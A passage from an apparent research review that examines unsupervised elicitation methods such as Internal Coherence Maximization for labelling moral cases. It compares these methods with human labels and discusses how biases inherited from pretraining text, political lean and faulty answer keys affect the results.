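Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found a similar effect with opinion surveys. They used ICM to infer how people in a given country or US political group would answer, then changed some of the labels to make them less coherent but no less accurate. Predictions on new questions were about eight percentage points better with the coherent labels as examples than with the altered ones. On the survey of countries, the altered examples were no better than no examples.

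These results seem to contradict the earlier calculations, in which random errors average out and systematic errors teach a model the wrong verdict, probably because the labels have a different role here. A model that reads a limited number of examples in a prompt has to infer which concept to apply, and random errors obscure that concept. ICM's errors tend to fit a concept the model already has, so they obscure it less, and the model might well make the same errors anyway. A model given coherent labels can therefore do very well on a test and still keep a consistent moral mistake from pretraining.

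### Labelling moral cases

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to four open base models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), and OLMo 2 (13 billion). They used the 2,024 Norm Bank items and cases from every part of ETHICS except character traits. Their table lists 1,024 cases for each of the four ETHICS parts, or 4,096 in total, but the text gives the sample as 2,024.

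On the Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched human labels at least 81% of the time with every model. When the researchers asked the base models directly, the smaller Llama did slightly better than chance, and the larger one reached about 75%. The chat versions of both scored about eight percentage points higher than the base versions, and adding many labelled examples to their prompts hardly helped. Fine-tuning the base models on their own ICM labels raised accuracy a little further. For three of the four models, this slightly outperformed fine-tuning on human labels.

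The results on ETHICS varied much more. The table gives the base model's accuracy when asked directly, followed by ICM's accuracy. Dashes mark results that the researchers report only in a chart.

| Part of ETHICS | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% → 86% | – | 67% → 96% |
| Deontology and justice | about 58% → 80% | below 80% → 94% | – |
| Utilitarianism | 52% → 60% | 76% → 82% | 49% → 60% |

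Models fine-tuned on human labels did better than ICM alone on ETHICS, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most parts.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the poor results on utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But the task only requires judging which of two events is more pleasant for one person. In their example, the narrator plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles whenever the narrator catches him or gets tired enough to take a nap without whining. Reasonable people could rank these either way. The prompt's confusing wording may also have lowered the scores, because it switches from which statement is "more useful" to whether one is "more pleasant".

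In a further experiment, the researchers labelled 4,000 Norm Bank examples with ICM and trained a reward model on them. They used this model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples, then trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model reached 71.3 to 75.4% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the final model won 71.7% of comparisons against an assistant trained with the one trained on human labels.

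That win rate is hard to interpret because Alizadeh and colleagues do not say who or what judged the comparisons. Surprisingly, the less accurate reward model produced the clear winner. The judge may have rewarded qualities, such as style, that the accuracy test does not measure.

### Problems with the comparison

Alizadeh and colleagues use chat models fine-tuned on human labels as the baseline, while ICM starts from base models. A difference in their results could therefore come from the labels or from the chat models' earlier post-training. Fine-tuning the same base model on each set of labels would isolate the effect of the labels.

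The rise from 67% to 96% is far too large to be due to chance, but a slight lead over human labels could easily be. With 2,024 cases and an accuracy of 81%, random sampling alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning uses some of the cases for training, which leaves fewer for testing and widens the margin.

The models' pretraining data may also have included the answers. ETHICS and the Norm Bank had been public for years when these models came out, but Alizadeh and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Wen and colleagues discuss it for their own benchmarks, and point out that Llama's accuracy is close to chance when they ask it directly. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model might reproduce memorised labels only after a prompt full of similar cases makes the dataset recognisable.

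Mistral's 96% on commonsense morality is especially suspect because it is higher than the 93.9% that the panel of Indian workers reached on the short commonsense cases. The samples differ, but it would be surprising if a small base model without labels matched the original annotators' verdicts better than a panel of people did. Memorisation could explain the score, and so could a simple cue in the wording, which EleutherAI's near-perfect scores on parts of ETHICS also suggested. A cue that runs through the whole dataset makes the labels highly predictable from one another, so ICM would tend to find it. Testing the models on cases written after their release would rule out memorisation, but not a cue in the wording.

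### The human-rights test

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran ICM on the 8,094 human-rights statements from the Delphi project. On average, the base models failed on 11.97% of the statements, the chat models on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. Delphi had failed on 1.3%. ICM reduced failures most for groups defined by appearance, continent of origin, race or socioeconomic status, and least for those defined by religion, sexual orientation or gender identity.

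The answer key is nearly uniform, which may favour ICM. Only seven of the 38 statements about the world as it is, such as "are held in slavery", count as false. In the version about how the world *should* be, the researchers reworded these seven, for example as "should not be held in slavery", so the correct answer is always "true". Labelling every statement "true" would therefore score perfectly on that version, although the consistency rule is supposed to prevent uniform labelling. On the original version, the same approach would have an error rate of 18.4%, so ICM evidently did more than this to reach 4.1%.

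The repetition in the test also helps ICM. The copies of a statement differ only in the group they name, so they are strong evidence for one another's labels. If a model marks "have the right to own property" as true for 200 groups and false for 13, ICM will tend to change the 13. This corrects the labels, but the researchers did not fine-tune the model on them, so a user who asks the same base model about homeless people alone may still get the biased answer.

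### How much random labels achieve

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM are responsible for its results. They used the four tasks from the original paper, none of which is about morality. They scored each method by where its performance fell between that of a base model asked directly and that of the same model given many correctly labelled examples.

The simplest method, which puts a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, closed 53 to 93% of the gap. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples still show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. When the task was to choose the better reply, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of correctly labelled examples.

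A more elaborate method prompts the model for labels, makes them logically consistent, and uses them as examples for the next round. After two rounds, it closed 83 to 100% of the gap without using ICM's scoring or annealing. The method may still increase mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label depends on earlier ones.

Alizadeh and colleagues did not test random labels, so nobody knows how much of Mistral's rise from 67% to 96% on moral cases came from coherence. If random labels closed 53 to 93% of that gap, Mistral would score between 82 and 94% with them. The model would still need some moral knowledge to score so well, which supports the claim that base models acquire it in pretraining. But the low scores on direct questions would mostly reflect an unfamiliar format, and ICM would account for much less of the improvement.

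Shrivastava and colleagues found three other problems:

- The original prompts ended with an unnecessary space, which made Llama likely to continue with a number and may have lowered the scores that ICM had to beat.
- For the misconceptions task, the consistency rule used the correct answers. It required all answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label, so one obvious falsehood could reveal the labels of the others.
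- When the team ran the published code on the better-reply task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. Without correct labels, a user would not know when to stop.

ICM also takes a lot of compute. Each step runs the model once for every label assigned so far, so labelling *n* cases takes at least about *n*²/2 runs, or roughly 33,000 for 256 cases and two million for 2,024. This is why Alizadeh and colleagues used small samples. Wen and colleagues developed a version that needs less compute, which trains a model on most of the labels and has it relabel the rest.

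Correct labels had a clear advantage with larger datasets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by around 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods improved less or not at all. They did not test ICM at this size. A likely reason for the advantage is that a model can learn new things from a large labelled dataset, whereas elicitation can only use what the model has already learned.

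### Coherence as regularisation

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why coherent labels might be accurate. The explanation relies on regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions so that a model does not just memorise its training data. Complexity here is the number of bits needed to write down all the labels, using the pretrained model's predictions as a code. A label with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a label that the model can predict from earlier ones takes very few. The most coherent labelling is the one with the shortest description. ICM is closely related to this method, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

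If *N* cases have correct labels, the researchers choose the labelling that best balances agreement with those labels against description length. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{4b + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where *b* is the number of bits needed to describe the correct labels. If *b* is 100 and δ is 0.05, the formula guarantees 80% accuracy with 10,000 labelled cases, but only 36% with 1,000. With no labelled cases, it guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues argue that optimising coherence alone can still work because the pretrained model already contains information from its training data, but they present this as a conjecture.

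They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the best lower bound comes from the model that most closely approximates the source of the correct answers. A pretrained model is the natural choice because it has learned from so much text. They acknowledge that the best worst-case bound may not give the best results in practice, and that they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation. For moral cases, the proof does not establish whose verdicts count as correct.

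Coherence can even favour a minority's verdicts. Suppose 30% of the people behind the pretraining text call every breach of workplace custom wrong, and the other 70% judge each case separately, accepting a given breach 80% of the time. On any single case, 56% of people find the breach acceptable. But the strict group's answers are perfectly predictable, and this matters more as the number of cases grows:

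| Number of cases | Probability of "wrong" for all | Probability of "acceptable" for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 56% |
| 4 | 30.1% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 7.5% |

With four or more cases, labelling them all wrong is more coherent than labelling them all acceptable, even though most people would accept each breach. With ICM's measure, three cases are enough. A majority vote would at least tend to return the majority's view on each case, whereas coherence favours the group with the most uniform opinions.

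An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows a similar effect on style. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and four emotional questions, then repeatedly rewrite each answer in light of the others. The scientific answers gradually became more like the emotional ones in style, until an explanation of photosynthesis included the phrase "biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this example because the effect was especially clear, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

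Too much optimisation can also reduce accuracy. In a test on maths problems, a small Llama model improved from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but its best score in each run averaged 45.9% and typically came around round 20.

Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic about moral progress. They argue that people came to recognise slavery as wrong partly because it was inconsistent with universal human rights, and that coherence optimisation formalises this process. But denying that enslaved people have those rights would also remove the inconsistency. In a model trained mainly on the writings of slaveholders, that denial might have a shorter description than the rejection of slavery.

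### Separate labels for different groups

ICM gives each case a single label, so a case that divides people 60/40 looks as settled as one on which everyone agrees. Mahbub and colleagues preserve some of the disagreement by naming a group in the prompt and running ICM separately for each group. The largest Llama model they tested predicted new survey answers about as well from examples labelled this way as from examples with the real answers. It scored 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real answers for 13 countries, and 81.9% and 81.0% for US political groups. Each group still gets only its most common answer, so the labels don't show disagreement within a country or party.

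Compared with giving no examples, the method did not significantly improve results for Nigeria, Russia or US independents, and results for Brazil got worse. The researchers suggest that pretraining text may represent some populations poorly. Independents may have seen no improvement because they have less in common with one another than party members do.

A few human labels can greatly improve accuracy. For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues supplied one real survey answer in each of four splits of the data, for the question where ICM's answer was least certain. Accuracy on new questions rose by more than 30 percentage points, to 70%. When they chose the questions at random, it was 42%. The large gain suggests that the search had found answers that were coherent but often wrong. The researchers used one fixed random seed, so the size of the gain may not be typical.

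### What people still supply

People don't label any cases for ICM, but they still write the task description, select the cases and decide which pairs of labels count as contradictory. The description has to name a concept the model has already learned, since ICM did no better than chance when the researchers' criterion was an arbitrary preference about poems. Wen and colleagues say people need to provide a task description or a set of principles because the algorithm otherwise gives them little control over the resulting model.

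Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, relies on such written principles. A model uses the principles to evaluate replies, and its evaluations are used to train an assistant. Wen and colleagues propose combining this method with ICM. People would write a principle, ICM would label which of two replies follows it more closely, and a reward model trained on those labels would guide the assistant's training. People would have to check that the model interprets the principle as they intended.

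Writing principles takes much less work than labelling thousands of cases, and an annotator can no longer mislabel a case by mistake. But a badly worded principle affects every case it covers. If the principle is to prefer replies that are "fair to employers and employees", the model's interpretation of "fair" will determine whether it favours advice to give notice before quitting. People who agree on the principle may disagree about that advice, and ICM will select the interpretation that makes the labels most predictable.

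## What unsupervised methods inherit from text and from the model

Unsupervised methods avoid annotators' labelling mistakes, but the people who wrote the language model's training text also made mistakes about right and wrong, and the model learned to predict what they wrote. When many writers excuse the same kind of conduct, the model learns to predict the excuse, and a method that searches for coherent labels may then label every case of that kind excusable.

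### How a slight lean becomes a uniform error

Suppose annotators label 1,000 cases in which someone reads a partner's messages without permission, all of which are wrong under the labelling rule. If the annotators make random errors 10% of the time, they mislabel about 100 cases, but a model trained on the labels still learns that such acts are wrong.

Now suppose that nobody labels the cases, but slightly more than half of the relevant passages in the pretraining text treat the act as understandable, so the base model gives "acceptable" a probability of 55% each time. If a program drew each label at random with these probabilities, about 550 would be wrong. ICM gives each case the more probable label, so nearly all 1,000 could be wrong. Each "acceptable" also becomes an example in the prompt for the other cases, making the same answer more probable for them. The finished labels would be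 highly coherent, and nobody could detect the problem from the score.

The model inherits mistakes that many writers share, but scattered mistakes in the text mostly cancel out, as annotators' slips do, because one careless post among thousands barely changes the model's probabilities.

Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes a more general version of this argument about computer vision. Researchers in that field often call a method unsupervised because it uses no labels. But photographers centre their subjects, and dataset makers decide which pictures to keep. An image search for "tiger" returns mostly standard poses, and one for "cup" often shows the handle on the right. A model trained on such pictures learns these habits even without labels. For one family of vision models, accuracy on a standard recognition test improved with more pictures centred on a single object, but dropped when the training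 data was more generic. Some of these models' success therefore depends on how people frame photographs.

People are probably just as selective when they write about conduct. Someone whose resignation led to a quarrel has more reason to post about it than someone whose employer wished them well, so a model may learn about resignations mainly from those that ended in quarrels. Developers also filter the text before training. Lao asks researchers to state which parts of a method need no labels and which depend on human choices like these. For moral cases, that statement would have to cover the pretraining text, which the person running ICM usually did not choose and often cannot inspect.

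### When another feature is more salient

Farquhar and colleagues showed that probes can learn a character's opinion instead of the right answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Using Llama 3.1 base models, they compared direct questions, prompts with random labels, CCS, PCA, and bootstrapping, in which a model's labels become the examples for its next round of labelling. They also trained probes on labels for a much easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

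In one experiment, the model saw a school maths problem with a correct and an incorrect solution, and had to say which was more correct. The researchers then added a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer of one randomly chosen solution. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed accuracy by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was the most salient of these features.

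Professors are usually right about school maths, so it is reasonable for a model trained on human writing to treat a professor's endorsement as evidence that an answer is correct. This failed only because the researchers had made the endorsements random. Moral cases contain similar cues, such as a manager who calls a resignation disloyal. If writers usually defer to such people, the model may reproduce that deference even when those people are wrong.

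A second experiment used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods mostly matched the political labels, as intended. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, all of them except combinations of PCA probes still matched political leaning better than correctness.

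The same thing happened with comments from a news site. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method that used no task labels, except bootstrapping, produced labels that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. So even when the question is clear, a method may label examples by a different property. If a researcher asks whether acts are wrong, the model may instead separate the acts that one political side condemns from the rest, and those labels could also be very coherent.

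The proportion of good and bad examples in the training data also matters. In a test on detecting malicious computer commands, Canavan and colleagues made 99% or 100% of the training examples harmless. They measured the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen harmless sequence better than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing would give 0.5. Only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.67 with the smaller one. On maths, CCS and PCA got worse when all the training solutions were correct, but did as well as before or better when all were incorrect. Hendrycks and colleagues paired each wrong act in their short commonsense cases with an acceptable one. A realistic sample of everyday conduct would contain mostly acceptable acts, so high scores on such balanced data may not carry over to it.

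### As confident about politics as about maths

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores for truth, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political claims scores in between. The researchers measured this with *relative confidence*. If *G* is the set of scores for the maths solutions and *P* the set for the political claims, with averages μ<sub>G</sub> and μ<sub>P</sub>, then

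$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when both kinds of item count equally, so the measure is the share of that variance that comes from within the maths scores. Suppose a method gives half the maths solutions a score of +1 and half −1:

| Scores for the political claims | Relative confidence |
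|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| All +1 | 67% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| All +2 | 33% |

Every method without task labels scored below 60%, although for some of them a correct solution had more than an 80% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one. If the political and maths scores have the same average, a value below 60% means that the political scores are spread at least 82% as widely as the maths scores, so the method's scores for contested claims are nearly as extreme as its scores for maths.

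The last row of the table shows that a value can also be low because a method has only learned to tell politics from maths, and so gives all political claims the same extreme score. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the study, gives this as the reason for some methods' very poor results. Other methods really were overconfident. Bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, much as the 55% lean in the example above turned into the same verdict on nearly every case.

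Canavan and colleagues' example of good performance was a probe trained on labels, with a target of 0.5 for political claims. The activations therefore contain the information needed to treat political claims differently from the others. But people had to label which claims were contested, and a set of unlabelled moral cases doesn't show which of them divide people 60/40.

The researchers did not run ICM itself, but used bootstrapping as a substitute that requires less compute. They also did not test any method that fine-tunes a model, so the study does not show how a model fine-tuned on ICM's labels would treat contested claims. Training on labels that follow political leaning would presumably make a model follow that leaning more consistently.

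### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components, in the hope that at least some of them captured the right concept. In one version, they counted each probe positively if its predictions matched those of the combination so far on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. The second remedy was to use the labelled number comparisons to weight the probes, or to train a CCS probe on both tasks at once.

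Neither was reliable. Combinations of PCA probes avoided political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, but no combination avoided toxicity on the news comments. The researchers also tried Laurito and colleagues' normalisation within clusters, but it hardly helped against the professor's opinion. These results somewhat overstate how well the methods work without labels, because the researchers used correct labels to choose each unsupervised probe's direction, as in the original tests of CCS. A developer without labels might not notice that a method had failed.

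For ethics, the counterpart of number comparisons would be a few undisputed verdicts, for example that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Such labels could help a probe distinguish moral wrongness from rudeness or bad luck. They would be much less useful for choosing between moral outlooks, because people who disagree about quitting a job without notice nearly all agree about torture, so the labels fit the views of both sides.

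### A preference that the model cannot guess

So far, the model had already learned the requested concept. Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a concept that the model could not have learned, the taste of an imaginary person who prefers poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, but they prompted the model only to say which poem was better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than guessing.

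The researchers designed this task to be impossible for ICM, so the failure is unsurprising, but it shows a limit of the method. A single word separates the good poems from the bad, and a supervised learner would need very few labels to learn this. A sentence in the prompt about the person's taste would probably also have been enough. ICM had neither the labels nor the sentence, so it could only apply ideas about good poetry that the model already had.

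The implications for minority moral views depend on how much people have written about them. Vegans, for instance, have published many arguments that eating meat is wrong, so a base model has probably learned their view well enough to apply it to new cases if the prompt names it. If the prompt contains only the question of whether an act is wrong, ICM will return the most predictable verdicts, which may not be the vegan ones. A small religious community may have written little, or written in a language that is rare in the training text. Its view is closer to the taste for the sun, and naming the community in the prompt may not help if the model hasn't learned what its members believe.

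Majority labels also remove minority views, but annotators have already expressed those views, so a dataset maker can preserve them by keeping the individual votes. ICM doesn't collect votes, so to include a minority view, someone would have to know that it exists and then describe it or collect labels from people who hold it.

### Whether more writers make a better sample

A defender of unsupervised methods can reply that pretraining text comes from millions of people, far more than any group of annotators, including the narrow group behind the Norm Bank. It should therefore contain a wider range of moral opinion.

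It probably does, but adding people reduces only the errors they make independently. By the formula given earlier for judges with correlated errors, a million people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count for no more than ten independent judges. Text also gives people unequal influence. Two annotators who each label 50 cases have the same influence, but someone who posts every day affects the training text far more than someone who never writes online.

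Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and used language models to classify their political leaning. In the pretraining data, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. For OLMo 3, they were 6.28 times as common in the supervised fine-tuning data and 4.46 times as common in the preference data, although a smaller share of those documents was political. The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the real imbalance may be larger.

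The researchers then compared the positions in the text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The correlation was about 0.91 for the OLMo base model and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. The results suggest that models take on the political lean of their text before any post-training, but Ceron and colleagues stress that they found an association and did not show a cause. The pretraining datasets also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model could match a dataset it was never trained on. Eight issues are too few to tell whether a match comes from the model's own training data.

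### Evidence that base models are close to neutral

Other studies support the defender. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rozado, who found that most chat models gave left-leaning answers on political tests while their base versions were comparatively neutral. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven open models. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that the other had flown into its airspace, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the order and roles of the countries. Their main results include only the 31 scenarios in which the answer usually reversed when they asked which country had acted *less* justifiably.

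Bladon and Bent found six of the seven base models nearly neutral towards China. The clearest case is Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its base version, trained mainly on Chinese text, did not differ significantly from neutral, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training shifted the answers in the direction expected from the developer's home country. Bladon and Bent exclude the seventh base model, GLM 4, from the neutrality claim because it behaved unlike the others and may already have been trained on instruction data.

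These findings refute the simple idea that Chinese text produces a pro-Chinese model. They are weaker evidence that base models have no preferences. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a bias that multiple-choice questions do not reveal. ICM's results make this more plausible, because suitable examples in the prompt brought out moral judgements that direct questions had not.

The results they call "nearly neutral" also span a noticeable range. All six base models leaned slightly against China on average, with odds of about two to one at the far end of the range. One model, Mistral, almost never chose either of the offered answers, so its result is unreliable. Odds of two to one correspond to 67%, and in the messages example a lean of only 55% was enough to turn nearly every label the same way.

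Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found differences between base models that remained after later training. They took ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and used each to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". In one pair trained by the same developer on the same human preferences, the Llama model's top answers were versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma model's were versions of "Love".

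The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way, and the difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. One-word answers are very different from verdicts on actions, but the Llama reward models also ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while the Gemma ones ranked words about care and loyalty higher. Choosing a base model to label moral cases may therefore resemble choosing a group of annotators. The difference is also evidence against the view that text from very many people produces a neutral average. If it did, it should not matter much which company collected the text.

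### Views from different countries

Training on a wide range of text does not always teach a model what people in different countries believe. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested models on topics such as divorce, euthanasia and drinking alcohol. They compared the probabilities of statements like "In Nigeria, divorce is always justifiable" and "… never justifiable", and correlated the results with two international surveys. The small pretrained models GPT-2 and OPT had correlations between −0.33 and 0.21. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reached only 0.16 on one survey and 0.15 on the other, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored −0.33 and −0.60.

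Some instruction-tuned models did much better, though one with 70 billion parameters scored close to zero on both surveys. The scores are also somewhat noisy. One survey asked people to rate behaviour from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted missing answers as 0, which makes a country with many missing answers look stricter than it is. Using ICM, Mahbub and colleagues got much more accurate answers about countries, so these models probably know more about national differences than their answers to direct prompts suggest.

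Studies of post-trained models find a clearer skew. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave personal dilemmas to three leading chat models and compared 840 responses with survey data from ten countries. On average, the models favoured individual choice over family and community more than people in those countries did. The gap was largest for Nigeria, but the models were less individualist than people in Japan. The gap was also larger for dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed for dilemmas about authority at work. A single label such as "Western" would therefore not predict a model's advice about quitting a job.

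It is unclear how language affects models' moral judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that these judgements match people's views well in some prompt languages and poorly in others. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), training mainly on English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also found that models clustered near those values. However, a model with further training on Arabic text did not move towards Arab values, and three Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text stayed on the self-expression side of the scale. The paper attributes the Western result mainly to the test, which consists of ten questions in English.

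### Labelled data can enlarge a lean too

A skew in chat models could come from text, post-training or both, so researchers need experiments that control what a model learns. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. On questions that the training data covered, the models gave the larger group's answer more often than its share of the data would suggest. This happened with all five combinations of training methods, and also when the researchers compared full answer distributions instead of only the most probable answers. The effect was weaker but still present on questions outside the training data.

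Supervision therefore doesn't protect minority views by itself, but it gives developers training data they can adjust. Liu and colleagues could remove a model's initial political preference, whatever it was, by fine-tuning the model again on a balanced mixture. Preference optimisation was less effective, making a strongly partisan model neutral only when a clear majority of answers came from the other side. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that the values a model acquires in supervised fine-tuning persist through later stages unless the preference data contrasts values strongly.

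Liu and colleagues also used the partisan models to train smaller ones on ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions in the data. The smaller models still acquired the partisan models' preferences. A developer who checks such data for political or moral content might find none, even though the data can pass on the opinions of the people whose answers trained the first model.

The reply about the number of writers is strongest when a researcher names a group and asks for its view, because a base model may have information about groups that no annotator belongs to. It is much weaker when a method returns one verdict per case, because the labels then lose the range of opinion in the text. The studies of base models mostly used direct questions. Running ICM on Bladon and Bent's scenarios with several base models would show how much optimizing for coherence enlarges a lean that barely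 appears in answers to direct questions.

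## Comparing the methods when the answer key is disputed

When some of the human labels in an answer key are wrong, a model scores higher by repeating those mistakes than by correcting them.

Suppose every case has two possible verdicts and 10% of the answer key's labels are wrong. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the key's. Model B matches the key 95% of the time, whether or not the key is right.

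| | Right, and the key is right | Right, and the key is wrong | Score against the key | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85.5% of cases | 9.5% | 86% | 95% |
| Model B | 85.5% of cases | 0.5% | 95% | 86% |

The two models are equally accurate on the questions where the key is right. Model B scores nine points higher against the key only because it reproduces nearly all of the key's errors, so it would score nine points lower than the other model against the correct answers.

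### Which methods a faulty key favours

Let *x* be the share of all cases on which the key is wrong and the model copies it, and *y* the share on which the key is wrong and the model gives the right verdict. Then

$$\text{score} - \text{accuracy} = x - y$$

If the answer key's errors are random, no model can predict them. An error rate of 10% then shrinks a true lead of five points to four but does not change the ranking of the methods. But a supervised model trained on labels from the same source learns systematic errors and scores points for repeating them.

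For an unsupervised method *U* and a supervised method *S* tested on the same key, *x* + *y* is the same for both, which gives

$$\text{acc}_U - \text{acc}_S = (\text{score}_U - \text{score}_S) + 2\,(x_S - x_U)$$

If the supervised method copies more of the answer key's errors, the scores make the unsupervised method look worse by comparison than it is. A slightly lower score is therefore weak evidence that the unsupervised method is less accurate. In the most extreme case, with a key that is 10% wrong, a supervised method could score almost 20 points higher and still be less accurate.

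When an unsupervised method outscores a supervised one, its true lead is at least as large as the measured one, provided that it copies no more of the key's errors than the supervised method does. This would strengthen the finding of Alizadeh and colleagues that three of four base models did slightly better after fine-tuning on ICM's labels than on human labels. But the condition may fail if the pretraining text included the dataset, because the base model may have memorised the key's errors. It may also fail if people who write online make the annotators' mistakes even more often than the annotators do.

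### Changing the topic and changing the annotators

Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) made an early direct comparison in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?* The task was to identify which moral foundations, if any, a Reddit comment expresses. They trained three RoBERTa classifiers, each on comments about one topic, and tested each on the other two topics. They also tested GPT-3 and a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, giving neither any labelled comments. The table gives F1 scores.

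| Model | Everyday life | US politics | French politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Smaller model, no moral labels | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa trained on everyday life | – | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa trained on US politics | 0.71 | – | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa trained on French politics | 0.75 | 0.68 | – |

The trained classifiers beat GPT-3 in five of six pairings. The topic changed between training and testing, but the labels came from the same project and the same small team of trained coders. A classifier could therefore gain points by applying the coders' habits to the new topic. The overall scores also depend heavily on recognising comments with no moral content, which make up most of the data. Every model did badly on the purity foundation, scoring between 0.05 and 0.29.

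GPT-3 is long out of date, but newer models have narrowed the gap only on some data. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) compares a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to detect moral foundations, with MoVa, a method that prompts a large language model without training it on the task. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a text expressing a foundation above one that does not, so guessing would give 0.50.

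| Texts | Fine-tuned on this collection? | Fine-tuned model | MoVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Yes | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Reddit comments | Yes | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| News | Yes | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Tweets in four languages | Yes | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Debate arguments | No | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Social Chemistry's rules of thumb | No | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbots | No | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Scenarios from psychology | No | 0.89 | 0.96 |
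| Brazilian Instagram comments | No | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The fine-tuned model leads by an average of 10 points on the collections it trained on and trails by about one point on the others. One would expect this drop if much of its lead came from learning how particular annotators label. However, the other collections differ in the kind of text as well as the annotators. Fu and Rizoiu suggest that a model fine-tuned on opinionated posts and news adapts poorly to abstract norms, which would explain some of the drop even if the labels had no errors.

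### One corpus and two answer keys

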